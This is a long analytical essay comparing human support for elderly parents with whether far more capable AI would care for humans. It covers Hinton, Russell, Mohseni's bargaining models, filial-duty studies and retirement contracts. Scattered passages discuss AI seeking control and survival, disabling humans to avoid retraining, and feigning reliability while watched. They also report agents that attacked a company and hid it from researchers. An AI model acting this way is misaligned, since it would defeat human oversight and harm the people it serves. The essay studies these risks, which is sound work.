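Hinton put forward the best-known proposal of this kind at an industry conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton argued any smart AI will soon acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He expects attempts to keep AI submissive to fail because it will be clever enough to get round them. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wants developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI, because he thinks an AI that doesn't parent people will replace them.

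Hinton also gave a reason why such care might last. Most mothers who could remove their own maternal instinct would not want to, because they don't want their babies to die. Similarly, an AI that cared about people would see that they would suffer if it stopped caring, so it would try not to change. This is a reason to expect care to persist once an AI has it, but it is not a method for making an AI care, and Hinton said that he did not know how to do that. By the same argument, an AI that cared about the wrong thing would be just as reluctant to change.

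He has since repeated the proposal. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) describes a dispute over it among cognitive scientists. Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026) reports a September 2026 interview in which Hinton said of today's systems that "their main concern is not our well-being" but whatever goal someone gives them. He imagined telling an AI to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one might conclude that it should get rid of people, while a very intelligent one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better. But an AI could understand what people meant without caring about it, just as a con man can understand his victim without caring about him.

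The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a different version of care, which Mohseni groups with Hinton's. Russell would give the machine only the goal of satisfying human preferences and leave it uncertain what those preferences are. If someone reaches for the off switch, the machine infers that it is doing something people don't want and lets them switch it off. In Mohseni's terms α is 1, so greater capability gives the machine no reason to keep more for itself.

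Russell's design therefore avoids the problem in the table, but it relies on the machine staying uncertain about what people want. A machine that was sure would learn nothing from seeing them reach for the switch. If it also thought they were making a mistake, it could conclude that ignoring them would serve them better, which would be a serious problem if it had misjudged what they wanted.

### A baby or an old parent

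Hinton's comparison leaves out that babies grow up. A baby will soon need its mother less and may one day look after her, whereas a mother with dementia will only need her son more. Humans living with far more capable AI would be like the baby in one way, since humanity could have many generations still to come. But they would be more like the old parent in that they would not catch up with the AI, however long it looked after them, and would already have lives and wishes of their own when it took over.

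Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, describes raising a child as preparing it to manage without its parents. Care late in life cannot have that aim, but Christian thinks it can still prepare people for what they have yet to go through, including death.

The difference between a child and an old person also affects when a carer may refuse a request. Christian suggests that a parent may keep a child away from an electrical socket partly because the child will grow up to be grateful. An old woman who wants to keep living alone despite her falls has no wiser later self who will be grateful. If her son overrules her, he needs some other justification, and so would an AI that overruled humans for their own good.

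Berggruen, in *How Do You Plan To Raise Your Super-intelligent Child?*, prefers to think of AI as humanity's child and would like it to learn filial piety, the Confucian reverence for one's parents. Confucius thought it wasn't enough to keep one's parents well fed, since people do as much for dogs and horses. Such respect suits a capable older person better than mothering does. But something has to instill it, and it arises in nature much less often than maternal care does.

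### Whether an AI would learn to care

In *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nearly all mammals and birds look after their young, but that the young look after their parents in only a few species, and not even in all primates. They trace the human habit to an unusual set of conditions. Human childhoods are long, people live in groups, and grown children who stay with the family can help raise their siblings. Old people pass on knowledge and mind their grandchildren, so families that kept them alive raised more descendants. None of these conditions is likely to hold for AI.

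On this account, care for old parents evolved because old parents were useful. But it evolved as a feeling, which doesn't stop when a particular parent stops being useful, so a son can go on loving a mother who has dementia. Care could therefore outlast the usefulness that produced it, at least as long as nothing selected against it. Whether anything would select against it in AI is a separate question. The rarity of filial care among animals shows that AI would probably not acquire it by accident. It is weaker evidence about what developers could achieve if they tried to produce it, much as the rarity of wheels in nature is little evidence about whether engineers can build them.

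Yudkowsky and Soares have a second objection, which would apply even if developers tried to make an AI care about people. Natural selection in effect trained humans to leave as many descendants as possible, yet people mostly want things that used to go along with having descendants and care little about how many they have. An AI trained to love its makers might similarly end up wanting something that merely went along with love during training, even if it knew exactly what people meant by love. It might keep people alive against their will. It might stop them having children, make the last generation fairly comfortable and take the rest of the universe for itself.

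Mohseni has a simple model of this problem, in which the AI cares about an imperfect measure of human welfare. Only a fraction ψ of that measure tracks how people actually fare, and the rest is a constant. The AI then behaves as if its care were

αψ / (1 − α + αψ).

If α is 0.97 and ψ is 0.1, this comes to about 0.76, which would be barely enough at a capability of 10 and much too little at 100. But this distortion is mild, because the AI cannot change the constant part of the measure. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that the rest of the measure would be something the AI could increase at people's expense, and in that case more care of that kind would make things worse.

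The best reply starts from the fact that today's language models learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing before anyone trains them to behave in a particular way. That writing includes love letters, nursing manuals and the complaints of old people whose children ignore them. Evolution could not make our ancestors want descendants in the abstract, because they had no such concept. A language model already has a detailed idea of what good care is, including how it differs from smothering someone, so training may only need to strengthen something already there. Developers can also test and correct a model before they release it, whereas evolution had no aim and no such checks.

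Yudkowsky and Soares expect the preferences of an AI trained on human writing to be connected to human preferences, but in a strange and complicated way. Human writing also includes many people who neglect their parents or flatter them for their money, and a model that learns to predict all of it can imitate any of them. Later training rewards the model for finishing tasks. Ma reports that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and hid what they were doing from researchers. Those agents had presumably been trained on as much writing about honesty as any other language model. The incident shows that a model can learn about good behaviour without reliably behaving well. It remains an open question whether better training could make models behave well reliably, and an argument from animals cannot settle it.

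### Care that takes over

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejected Hinton's proposal the day after he made it. Egan reports that she said nobody should be asked to give up their dignity, and called for AI that preserves human agency. Hinton himself sees part of the difficulty, and told his interviewer in 2026 that even a very benevolent AI much smarter than people would often take control away from them just to get things done.

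Becker's model shows why paternalism becomes worse when people have nothing of their own. A paternalistic son might pay for his mother's heating instead of giving her cash. If she already spends 15 on heating and he pays 10 of it, she can spend the 10 she saves on something else, so his gift is as good as cash. Once she has no money, she gets only the heating he chose. She has lost a say in how she lives, even if he still spends as much on her.

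Christian finds an extreme case in E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a Machine feeds, houses and entertains everyone. It also kills babies who look likely to grow up strong, since they would never be happy in the life it provides. Christian argues that a carer has to accept people as they are, and should help them look after one another and, where possible, stop needing care. Giving people what they seem to want isn't enough, because a machine that learned a compulsive gambler's wishes by watching him would help him gamble.

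Russell calls one likely result human enfeeblement, and compares the people in such a world to passengers on a cruise ship run by machines. They would gradually lose the knowledge they needed to run their own civilisation. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks they would also lose something more important, the ability to care about things themselves. Rousse regards this ability as a set of skills that people keep only by practising them, including noticing that something matters, putting it into words, committing to it without knowing how it will turn out, and keeping promises to others. An AI that drafts every letter and settles every awkward decision takes away that practice, and Rousse calls this catering, as opposed to caring.

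Rousse's argument is philosophical and includes no measurements, and people have handed over many skills before without losing interest in life. But enfeeblement would matter even to passengers who were happy on the cruise ship, because they might not notice if the machines stopped caring about them, or be able to do much about it.

Mohseni adds the wish for control to the bargaining model. Suppose people value being able to correct the AI so much that no increase in consumption would make up for losing that ability completely. An AI with all the bargaining power will then leave them better off than before only if

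α ≥ ρg / (ρg + c),

where c is the weight people put on control, ρ is the chance that they would use full control to correct the AI, and g is how far the AI achieves its goal when nobody corrects it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If c is 0.5 and g is 1, the AI needs an α of at least 0.17 when ρ is 0.1, and at least 0.67 when correction is certain. The more effective human oversight is, the more an AI has to care about people before it will accept that oversight. This minimum applies even if the AI's goal is satiable, but unlike the one for resources it does not rise with capability.

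## The view that norms and laws can secure support

A son who gains nothing from his mother and feels little for her may still support her because he thinks he should or because a court will make him. If he has absorbed the duty, he may act on it even when nobody is watching, which could protect a mother with dementia. If he only fears the court, she depends on someone noticing that he has stopped and being strong enough to make him resume. Families have relied on both duty and law for centuries. Some people who hope that humans can live safely alongside much stronger AI also put their trust in law.

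### Duties that children absorb

Silverstein, Conroy and Gans, who study ageing families, call this kind of absorbed duty moral capital, meaning the values that oblige children to look after their parents. Parents build it by setting an example, talking to their children about what they owe, and sending them to schools and churches that teach the same thing. In principle it helps even bad parents. A mother who gave her son little and quarrelled with him for years can't count on his gratitude or love, but he may still help her if he grew up believing that children should look after their parents. Moral capital could also keep an otherwise selfish son helping once he has nothing more to gain.

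Silverstein and colleagues tested the idea on 379 pairs of mothers and grown children from a long-running survey in Southern California. In 1985 the mothers answered six questions about how much responsibility adult children should take for parents in need, from keeping them company to giving them a home. The children answered the same questions in 2000, when the mothers were 72 on average and the children 48. The researchers used the answers to score each person's sense of duty from 0 to 24. The children also reported how often they did their mothers' chores, drove them places, looked after them when they were ill and helped them wash or dress. The researchers scored this help from 0 to 28.

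Children who felt a stronger sense of duty than their brothers and sisters helped more, but only in families where the mother had held strong views in 1985. Even this result was weak, since a pattern that strong would turn up by chance nearly 7% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. The children also reported their beliefs and their help in the same survey, so some may have come to believe in the duty because they were already helping.

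In *Why care?*, Vangen and Herlofson (2023) avoided that problem by measuring beliefs ten years before they measured help. In 2007 Norwegians aged 40 and over rated, from 0 to 10, how far they agreed that children should take responsibility for the care of parents in need. They also rated how satisfied they were with their relationship with each parent. In 2017 about a quarter of them were helping a parent at least once a month. Across 2,193 parent-child pairs, belief in the duty made no detectable difference to who helped, but each extra point of satisfaction with the relationship raised the chance of monthly help by 1.4 percentage points and of weekly help by 1.1. Vangen and Herlofson also cite an earlier finding that Norwegian women believe in the duty less than men do but are more likely to help their parents often.

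By contrast, a German study, *The intergenerational transmission of filial norms and children's provision of long-term care* (Diederich, König and Brettschneider, 2023), found that among people who had a parent needing regular help with things like eating or dressing, those who believed more strongly in a duty to care for parents were more likely to help. Participants' beliefs tended to resemble those of their parents and, to some extent, those of people living nearby, as one would expect if families and communities teach the duty.

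The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Norway guarantees its old people public care and puts no legal duty on their children to provide it, so a Norwegian who believes firmly in a duty to parents may think the municipality is already meeting it. The Norwegian sample also included many parents who needed no help. Vangen and Herlofson allowed for this statistically, but the effect of a duty that applies only to parents in need would still be harder to detect in such a sample. Earlier research is just as divided. *Evolution of the Conceptualization of Filial Piety in the Global Context* notes that early studies found no clear link between what parents said they expected of their children and how much help they got.

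On this evidence, teaching children the duty probably does some good, but whether they say they believe in it is a poor predictor of what they will do. An AI's statement that it ought to look after people would deserve at least as much doubt.

### The farm in exchange for a promise

Parents who did not want to rely on a son's conscience could get his promise of support in writing. From the Middle Ages onwards, farmers in much of northern and central Europe handed over their farms in return for lifelong food, lodging and care. The new farmer was usually one of their children but could be a stranger. Clark (1982), in *Some Aspects of Social Security in Medieval England*, finds the best evidence of these private pensions in the records of manor courts. According to *Nordic retirement contracts and the economic situation of widows* (2007), the contracts generally gave Nordic widows an adequate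 living. A widow got her own heated room, clothing, and more food than many families had. She could go on spinning and milking, but the contract excused her from heavy work.

The contracts also provided for quarrels. In *Verträge als Instrumente*, Hagen, Lanzinger and Maegraith describe Urban Hofer, a farmer who handed his holding to his son Domenig. If Hofer and his wife could not get on with Domenig, they could leave after consulting the local court. A new contract would then have to guarantee them either upkeep for life or a fixed sum. *Scope for Action in Peasant Retirement Provisions* finds that most contracts on the Austrian estate of Aspang between 1780 and 1829 had clauses for conflict. Married couples who retired there often kept some animals and the produce of a few fields, which left them less dependent on the new farmer.

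Barczyk and colleagues warned against signing over assets for a promise of care, but the law gave Swedish farmers who did so some protection. Lundh and Olsson (2002) describe these contracts in *The institution of retirement on Scanian estates in the nineteenth century*. In the Middle Ages, retiring parents gave up running the farm but owned it until they died, so they could take it back if their child neglected them. After a law of 1734, ownership passed when the parties signed the contract, but lawyers treated the farm as a conditional gift, which the parents could still revoke if the child broke the terms. The parties also registered the contract as a mortgage on the farm, so any buyer had to go on supporting the old couple and would pay less for the farm.

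Courts did enforce such contracts. In Renaissance Leuven, in what is now Belgium, a sick widow named Yde transferred her property to a man named Arnt, who promised to care for her and then left her in want. Her neighbours could testify for her because she had often begged them for help, and the court gave her the property back. In another case from the town, an old man had moved in with his nephew, a butcher, and could not stand the smell of meat and intestines. The court decided that the nephew was looking after him properly and held the old man to the contract. Such cases show that the threat of losing the property was real, but not how many neglected parents never went to court. Unlike Yde, who could explain what had happened to her, a widow with dementia would have needed someone else to bring the case.

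People who had less to hand over also got less from these contracts. Lundh and Olsson compare farmers who owned their land with tenants on large estates in Scania, in southern Sweden. Tenants made the same kind of agreement but usually got a worse pension. The landlord could object to an early retirement or to the size of the pension, and tenancy contracts often let him evict a widow a year after her husband died. But he had a reason to let tenants have pensions, because the parish had to look after its poor and he paid much of the cost. People without land had nothing to exchange, so they relied on their children if they could, and many ended up on poor relief.

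A parent must also have some use for what the court returns. Meidert & Kollegen's *Wir wollen unseren Hof zurück* (2025), a German law firm's advice to farmers, warns that parents can seldom undo a transfer and questions the sense of reclaiming a farm they can no longer work. A Swedish farmer could answer that he would offer it to somebody else in return for better care. The right to take the farm back is therefore useful to such a parent only if someone else would accept it, much as a mother's threat to change her will works only if she has another possible heir. Humans who reclaimed a power grid they no longer knew how to run would also have to find someone else to run it, possibly another AI.

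### Support by order of a tribunal

A parent who has no farm to hand over can still get support if the state requires her children to provide it. Under the Singapore law reproduced in Singapore Statutes Online's *Maintenance of Parents*, residents aged 60 or over who cannot support themselves can ask a special tribunal to order their children to pay them. According to National Library Board's *Maintenance of Parents Act*, an older guide to the law, a conciliation officer first tries to settle the case, and lawyers cannot represent either side before the tribunal. From 1996 until the guide appeared, parents made 1,411 applications and the tribunal issued 1,047 orders. More fathers than mothers applied, and applicants were likely to be widowed or divorced.

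Few parents use the law, and for a time the number was falling. Seedly's *Number of seniors going to the authorities to seek maintenance from kids*, which reposts a report from *The Straits Times*, says that the commissioner who handles these cases saw 286 old people in 2011 and 98 about a decade later. The ministry attributed the fall to people reaching old age with more savings. In *PAP MPs take the lead in protecting aged parents and abused children*, published in the governing party's magazine, Petir, a member of parliament says that conciliation resolves 90% of cases, though a child may not keep paying after a case is resolved. These figures also do not count the children who pay without being asked because they know the law exists, which may be the law's largest effect.

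Singapore changed the law in 2023. According to MSF, the ministry responsible, parents with a record of abandoning, abusing or neglecting a child now need the tribunal's permission to claim from that child. In this respect the legal duty resembles a debt, which a parent who gave nothing may not be able to collect. Another change helps parents who cannot or will not complain. Chua told parliament (*Speech by Mr Eric Chua*) that the commissioner would be able to trace a destitute parent's children and call them to conciliation even if the parent had filed no claim, which gives an old man in a welfare home some of the protection that Yde got from her neighbours.

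India's Maintenance and Welfare of Parents and Senior Citizens Act of 2007 lets old people claim support from their children through tribunals. It also applies when an old person gives away property on condition that the new owner provides for the giver's basic needs. If the new owner fails to do so, the law treats the gift as if he had obtained it by fraud or pressure, and a tribunal can cancel it.

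Parents who trust their children may not write the condition down properly. In the case that reached the Supreme Court in January 2025, Urmila Dixit had given her house to her son. Under a separate note dated the same day, he was to look after his parents for life, and she could take the gift back if he did not. She later complained that he had mistreated her. A panel of the state's High Court let him keep the house because the deed contained no clause allowing her to revoke the gift. The Supreme Court read the two documents together and returned the house to her. It reasoned that Parliament had passed the act to protect old people, so courts should interpret it generously. It also confirmed that tribunals can evict a child and give the parent possession. Without that power, a cancelled gift might be worth little to the parent.

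In all these cases, the parent wins because somebody stronger than the child takes her side. A son may be richer and fitter than his mother and may already own her house, but the police are stronger than he is. A mother who has no leverage left can therefore rely on the state's. The state has reasons to help her because taxpayers may have to support her if her son does not, and because most judges and voters have parents and expect to grow old.

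### Humans as retirees

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to AI. He thought people worried too much about whether future robots would share human values and too little about whether they would obey the law. Someone choosing a country to retire to, he argued, looks for a place where she can buy what she likes cheaply and won't lose her home or savings to thieves, rather than consulting a survey of the inhabitants' values. She doesn't much mind that the locals have no use for her work, as long as they respect her property.

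Humans would be in her position once robots could do everything much better. Humans would then have little to sell, but they could live on what they owned. Since the robots' economy would be enormous, even a modest holding might buy a comfortable life. Mohseni treats this as a version of the hope that humans can prosper whatever AI cares about.

Hanson argued that robots would leave human property alone. Robots would own things, make deals and quarrel, so they would need law to keep the peace among themselves. If the same law protected humans, a robot that robbed them would be attacking rules that other robots relied on. Property law protects a retired foreigner in Spain for a similar reason, even though Spaniards did not create it for her sake. It would be awkward to run land registers and banks that worked for everybody except her.

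Hanson's argument would be strongest if people and AIs held shares in the same companies and many AIs were themselves fairly weak, because taking from the weakest owners could then alarm the next weakest. But a legal system can protect some owners well and others badly. In 1823 the United States Supreme Court held that private buyers could not get a valid title to land directly from Native American tribes. It went on protecting settlers' titles, and the settlers did not lose confidence in their own deeds. AIs could likewise treat human owners differently from themselves, and the two groups would be easy to tell apart.

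AIs could also leave humans poor without breaking the law. They could vote for taxes on idle property, or lobby for them if they had no vote. They could also bid up the price of food and land, so that a human's fixed income bought less. Retirees today face both risks, but they have some protection because there are many of them and they vote.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein start by imagining humans and AIs that have different goals and could seriously harm each other. Humans may want to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals they dislike, which gives the AI a reason to disable them first. Humans can foresee this, so they have a reason to attack before the AI does. Both sides would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other to keep it.

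One proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. At present, an AI could not sue someone who broke a promise to pay it for its work, and it could not legally own the money anyway. With these rights, humans and AIs could begin with small deals and go on to larger ones, so that each would have something to lose by attacking the other.

Suppose trade with humans is worth 10 a year to an AI, and the AI values each year's trade 90% as much as the previous year's. All the trade to come, including this year's, is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. The AI will not give that up to seize human property worth 80. But if humans become less useful and the trade is worth only 1 a year, its total value falls to 10 and the AI does better by seizing the property. Mohseni also objects that the gains from trade disappear as the AI stops needing humans.

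Salib and Goldstein recognise this limit and set aside the most capable AIs. In a passage that Mohseni quotes, they write that such AIs "may simply not need anything from humans" and may run no risk by attacking them. Their proposal could still make the period before such AIs exist less dangerous, but it was not meant to protect people who have nothing left to offer.

### What the strong owe the powerless

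In 1751, the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that they were "incapable of all resistance" and could never make humans feel their resentment. Hume thought that humanity would require people to treat them gently, but that people would owe them no justice. In his view, the creatures also could not own property, since they would keep anything only as long as their masters allowed.

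Hume argued that people invented justice because it was useful to them. Rules about property let people who can help or hurt one another live together and prosper. If one side can take what it wants, it gains nothing by agreeing to such rules. He remarked that Europeans had thought themselves so superior to Native Americans that they abandoned the restraints of justice, and even of humanity, in dealing with them.

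Hanson's retirees are counting on property, but they have no way to resist, and Hume says creatures that cannot resist cannot have property. If he is right, the best the retirees could hope for is gentle treatment. It might well be comfortable, but they would have no right to it.

David Gauthier developed a stricter version of this view in 1986. He tried to derive morality from the rules rational people would accept because each gained from them, without assuming that they cared about one another. Anyone who can contribute nothing has no place in such an agreement. Gauthier accepted that this left out animals and people born with very severe disabilities, though others might still look after them out of affection.

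Gauthier did not think that a morality based on mutual advantage left out the old, because they had earned their support by working earlier in life. Humans could make the same argument to AI, since they built it and supplied everything it learned from. But a purely self-interested AI would already have those benefits and could not lose them by refusing to support humans in return. Gauthier argued that it can be rational to become someone who keeps bargains even when breaking them would be more advantageous. Other people can partly see what sort of person you are, and they prefer to deal with those who keep their word. For example, a son known to be reliable gets the family farm, and he is still reliable when his parents are too weak to take it back.

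An AI might gain in the same way if humans could see how it would behave before they gave it power. But humans would have to be good at telling real reliability from a convincing imitation, and the AI would have to stay reliable once nobody whose opinion mattered to it was watching. Critics of Gauthier have long objected that self-interested people would drop such a disposition as soon as it stopped benefiting them.

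In 1990, Allen Buchanan criticized the whole approach, arguing that people have rights because of what they are like in themselves, not because of their ability to help or harm others. A mother with dementia can be frightened, cold or in pain, and these seem better reasons to think her son owes her something than any ability to mind his children.

Buchanan also pointed out that who can contribute depends on how people organise their work. Someone who cannot read could be a good farmhand but would struggle to find a job in a city of offices. The people who built the offices could not fairly tell him that they owed him nothing because he was useless, since their own choices had made him so. By the same argument, companies that build AI to replace people cannot excuse themselves by saying that those people no longer contribute anything. The companies would owe them some consideration before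 choosing to build it.

I find no... 

reason in any of this to visit my mother, a selfish son might reply, and he need not have misunderstood Buchanan. Buchanan's argument is about what the strong owe the weak, while Hume was also explaining why the strong would bother to keep rules at all. An AI that acted on Buchanan's argument would have to care about people or have absorbed a duty towards them.

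### Who enforces the law

A law that still bound AI after humans had lost all leverage would keep humans safe, as Mohseni accepts. But somebody would have to enforce it, so the law moves the problem to the enforcer without removing it. If the enforcer were another AI, humans would depend on whether that AI cared about them. If the law worked through a constraint inside the AI itself, the AI would already be aligned to that extent. If AI remained a tool, humans would depend on the people who controlled it.

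This is a strong objection to the claim that values don't matter as long as there is good law, but it does not make law useless. Developers may find it easier to build an AI that respects property than one that wants people to flourish, because property rules can be written down and checked. Enforcers would also need less goodwill than benefactors, since they would only have to stop others from taking what humans already owned. But an AI that follows the letter of the law may find loopholes, and it could help write later laws.

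### Settling the terms in time

Parents who exchanged a farm for a pension settled the terms while they could still refuse to give up the farm. Hadeland Lag's *Estate Pensions* translates an 1859 Norwegian contract, whose terms a court had to approve, between a son and the father who had sold him the farm. Mohseni similarly recommends that humans bind AI to future terms while they can still halt its development.

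The two-period model described earlier shows why. Suppose that humans now hold about 24% of resources, which leaves them a little better off than before AI, and that the AI produces 0.76 units with the rest. If they let development continue, the AI will become ten times as productive and stop needing them. It could promise to leave them their 24% and would still produce 7.6 units. But keeping that promise would mean giving up 2.4 units for nothing in return, so an AI that didn't care about them would break it. Humans who foresee this will halt development, and the AI will go on producing only 0.76 units.

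If the AI could make a binding commitment, any human share between 24% and about 92% would leave both sides at least as well off as they would be under a halt. The share they agreed on would depend on their bargaining power at the time. The bargaining formula gives humans a little under half if power is equal, and about 30% if the AI has nine tenths of it. Humans would have nothing to bargain with once they could no longer halt the AI.

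Mohseni proves that humans who would halt development under one forecast would also halt it if they expected the AI to be more independent, to have more bargaining power, or to be able to harm them more. The proof assumes that humans act together and that halting preserves their existing deal. If one country stopped and another continued, the first might lose its bargaining power without preventing anything. The threat to halt is much weaker if governments cannot agree to carry it out.

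Even if people could make such an agreement with an AI, they would need a way to bind a party that might later outthink whoever enforced it. A Swedish farmer could rely on a pension registered as a mortgage because the courts would still be stronger than his son twenty years later. Mohseni writes that the tools for enforcing commitments on AI still have to be built, and that human leverage gives people time to build them.

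## The view that the strong help the weak because they expect to be weak later

A son who expects to grow old has a reason to support his mother if he believes that how he treats her will affect how his children treat him. He has this reason even if he won't inherit her house and no court would make him support her.

### A chain of selfish people

The economist Paul Samuelson (1958), in *An exact consumption-loan model of interest*, studied an economy in which one generation follows another forever. In a simple version, people live for two periods. Each person grows 20 sacks of grain in the first period and is too old to work in the second, and grain rots, so nobody can save it for old age. The old cannot borrow from the young because they will die before they can repay, and the only people who could feed today's young later are still children with nothing to trade. So if people rely on the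 market, the old starve. If every worker instead gave 10 sacks to an old person, everyone would eat 10 sacks in each period. If the population grew so that there were three workers for every two old people, each old person would get 15 sacks after giving only 10.

Samuelson thought money could have the same effect, since the young will sell grain for pieces of paper if they expect the next generation to do the same.

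Everyone gains if everyone gives, but a selfish worker would gain more by keeping all 20 sacks and still collecting 10 in old age. Hammond (1975), in *Charity*, showed how selfish people might still go on giving. Suppose people support their parents if and only if their parents supported the grandparents. If a woman looked after her own mother, her son then has to look after her, or his children will have grounds to refuse him support. Her claim depends on what she did decades ago, so she keeps it even after losing her money and her memory, but she has no claim if she neglected her own mother.

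Cigno (1993), in *Intergenerational transfers without altruism*, extended the idea to what he called a family constitution, a set of unwritten rules about what working adults owe their children and their old parents. Anyone who breaks the rules loses the right to support, and refusing to support a rule-breaker does not itself break the rules. The family needs no outside enforcer because each generation saves money by withholding support from parents who broke the rules.

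A son can also leave the arrangement by having no children, giving his mother nothing and putting the money in a bank. Suppose the rules require him to spend 10 on his mother and 10 on raising a child, who will give him 30 when he is old. He does better by obeying the rules if the bank would turn his 20 into 25, but better by leaving if it would turn his 20 into 35. A high enough return on savings can therefore end a family's support for its old people, even if nobody's feelings about them change.

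### Where the chain breaks

Suppose everyone knows that the hundredth generation will be the last. Its members will have no children to support them, so they gain nothing by supporting their parents. The ninety-ninth generation can foresee this and has no reason to give either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, so nobody ever gives anything. Shell, in *Overlapping Generations*, attributes the related market failure in Samuelson's model solely to the fact that time has no end. If there were a last generation, a rule that made every worker give 10 sacks would leave each of its members 10 sacks poorer.

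Support for the weak is less likely to break down if nobody knows which generation will be the last. If each generation thinks there is a 90% chance that another will follow, it counts the support it would receive later at 90% of its value, and that may be enough reason to help the weak now.

The chain also breaks if people cannot see what others did. A grandson who never knew his great-grandmother has to take the family's word for how she lived and who looked after her. He needs to know because, if his father refused to support his own mother, the father may have been selfish or may have been punishing her for neglecting hers. To tell which, the grandson has to know what his grandmother did and whether she had a good excuse. Families that live in one village can keep track of this fairly well, but those scattered over several countries may not, and a son who lives far from his children can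 lie to them.

### Teaching by example

The demonstration effect, which Cox and Stark introduced in *Intergenerational Transfers and the Demonstration Effect* (1996), requires less record-keeping. The children only have to copy how their parents treat the grandparents, without judging whether anyone deserves support.

In *On the Demand for Grandchildren* (Cox and Stark, 2004), a mother chooses how much to do for her own mother, x. With probability π her daughter will simply imitate her, and will do x for her in turn. Otherwise the daughter will work out what is best for herself and do some other amount, y, which the mother cannot influence. The mother chooses x to maximise

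π·U(x, x) + (1 − π)·U(x, y),

where the first term in each bracket is the help she gives, which costs her effort, and the second is the help she gets. She goes on giving until a little more help would cost her as much as it is worth to receive, multiplied by π. If she has no children, or her children never imitate her, she gives nothing.

Suppose a woman gives up 10 to support her mother now, and support from her own daughter will be worth 40 to her in thirty years. She counts a benefit that far away at half its value, so it is worth 20 to her today. If supporting her mother raises the chance of getting that support by 0.6, the expected return is 0.6 × 20 = 12, which is more than the 10 she gives up. With an increase of only 0.4, the expected return is 8, so she would lose by helping.

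A mother's reason to set an example depends on how much it raises the chance that her daughter will help her later. A daughter who loves her mother may be 90% likely to help whatever the mother does. A good example can then raise the chance by at most 10 percentage points, which is worth 2 if the help is worth 20. Selfish parents with affectionate children therefore have the least reason to set an example.

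Imitation also protects the arrangement from the last-generation problem, because a daughter who has learned to look after her parents will do it out of habit, even if she has no children of her own. But this works only because some children copy without calculating. In a family where everyone calculated, and knew that everyone else did, π would be zero.

Saving is also an alternative to this kind of support. *Shaping intergenerational relationships the demonstration effect* (Jellal and Wolff, 2000) shows that people in such a model give their parents more when other investments pay badly and when they expect to live long. In the model in *Demonstration Effect and Dynamic Efficiency* (Thibault, 2016), the support disappears if the economy is dynamically efficient, which roughly means that the return on saving is at least as high as the rate of economic growth.

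### What the surveys found

For the theory to be right, children must copy how their parents treat their grandparents, and parents must support the grandparents partly to set an example for their children. There is better evidence that children copy their parents than that parents have this motive.

In a survey of 13,008 American households from the late 1980s, Cox and Stark found that people whose grandparents had moved in with the family when they were children were 27% more likely to have had their own parents move in with them. The difference remained after they controlled for the respondents' income and wealth and for their parents' income. They had no figures for the grandparents' income, so some of these families may have been too poor, generation after generation, to run separate homes. But people who had lived with a grandparent were also more likely to agree that children should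 take in parents who are too old to live alone, which poverty explains less easily. In a survey from 2000, 46% of 1,086 respondents agreed that they did for their parents what their parents had done for the grandparents, and 25% disagreed.

Experiments, unlike surveys, can rule out that parents and children behave alike for some other reason, such as shared genes. Cox and Stark describe a 1967 experiment in which schoolchildren won prizes in a game and could give some of them to charity. Those who had watched an adult give were more likely to give. But children also absorb a duty to their parents by copying, and the fact that they copy does not show that anybody set the example in order to profit from it.

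Cox and Stark tested the motive by looking at whether people with children see more of their own parents. People with a child had 7% more visits and phone calls with their parents, and people with a child over 18 had 14% more. People with several younger children had less contact, perhaps because the children take up so much time. These results support the theory only weakly, because a child over 18 is probably less impressionable than a child of eight, and a visit may happen because the grandmother wants to see her grandchildren or has offered to mind them.

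Their second test is more ingenious. If people with children treat their parents better, selfish parents should want grandchildren and be willing to pay for them. So Cox and Stark studied 1,819 households that had bought a home, about a fifth of which had received help, mostly from relatives. The estimated chance of getting help was 25% for buyers who had earlier said they definitely wanted a child and that housing mattered to the decision, compared with 13.6% for those who definitely did not want a child and were less concerned about housing.

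Many parents would help simply because they like grandchildren. Cox and Stark reply that parents responded to these plans when the buyer was a single son but hardly at all when she was a single daughter. Cox and Stark had predicted this difference because women live longer than men and tend to marry older men, so they are more likely to end up widowed and in need of their children. A daughter therefore already has a strong reason to raise children who will look after her, and her parents need not pay her to do it. The result fits the theory, but it would also fit parents who loved all their grandchildren equally and thought that a man should provide the house.

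### Daughters and sons

The same reasoning implies that mothers should do more than fathers to set an example. In *Gender differentiation in intergenerational care-giving and migration choices*, Stark and Cukrowska-Torzewska (2018) tested this with data on how far grown children in four European countries live from their parents. They used distance because a daughter who lives nearby can visit often and bring her children. Daughters with children lived closer to their parents than childless daughters or childless sons did. They also lived closer than sons with children, though this difference was statistically significant only in Belgium and France. Stark and Cukrowska-Torzewska attribute the lack of significance in Denmark and Sweden to generous state care, which gives mothers there less need to teach their children to look after them.

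They acknowledge that a mother may also live near her parents because they help with the children. Employment is another possible explanation. Bonsang and Costa-Font (2023), in *The "Demise of the Caregiving Daughter"?*, find that daughters provide more care than sons in European countries where far fewer women than men have jobs, and that the effect of having daughters fades where the gap is narrow. Scandinavia has both generous state care and a narrow employment gap, so a comparison of four countries cannot separate the two explanations.

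The sex of the grandchildren provides a better test. If boys mainly copy their fathers and girls their mothers, a father should do more for his parents when he has a son to watch him. *The Role of Social Norms in Old-age Support* (Shi, 2018) tested this in China. Some families there had used abortion to avoid having girls, so families with sons may have differed from families with daughters in other ways. Shi therefore used the sex of the first child together with a 2003 ban on sex-selective abortion, which left more of the outcome to chance. Parents with children of their own sex were more likely to support the grandparents. The pattern was clearer for fathers in the countryside and for mothers in the cities. *A causal test of the demonstration effect theory* (Mitrut and Wolff, 2009) likewise found that young daughters and young sons in Romania affected their parents' contact with the grandparents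 differently.

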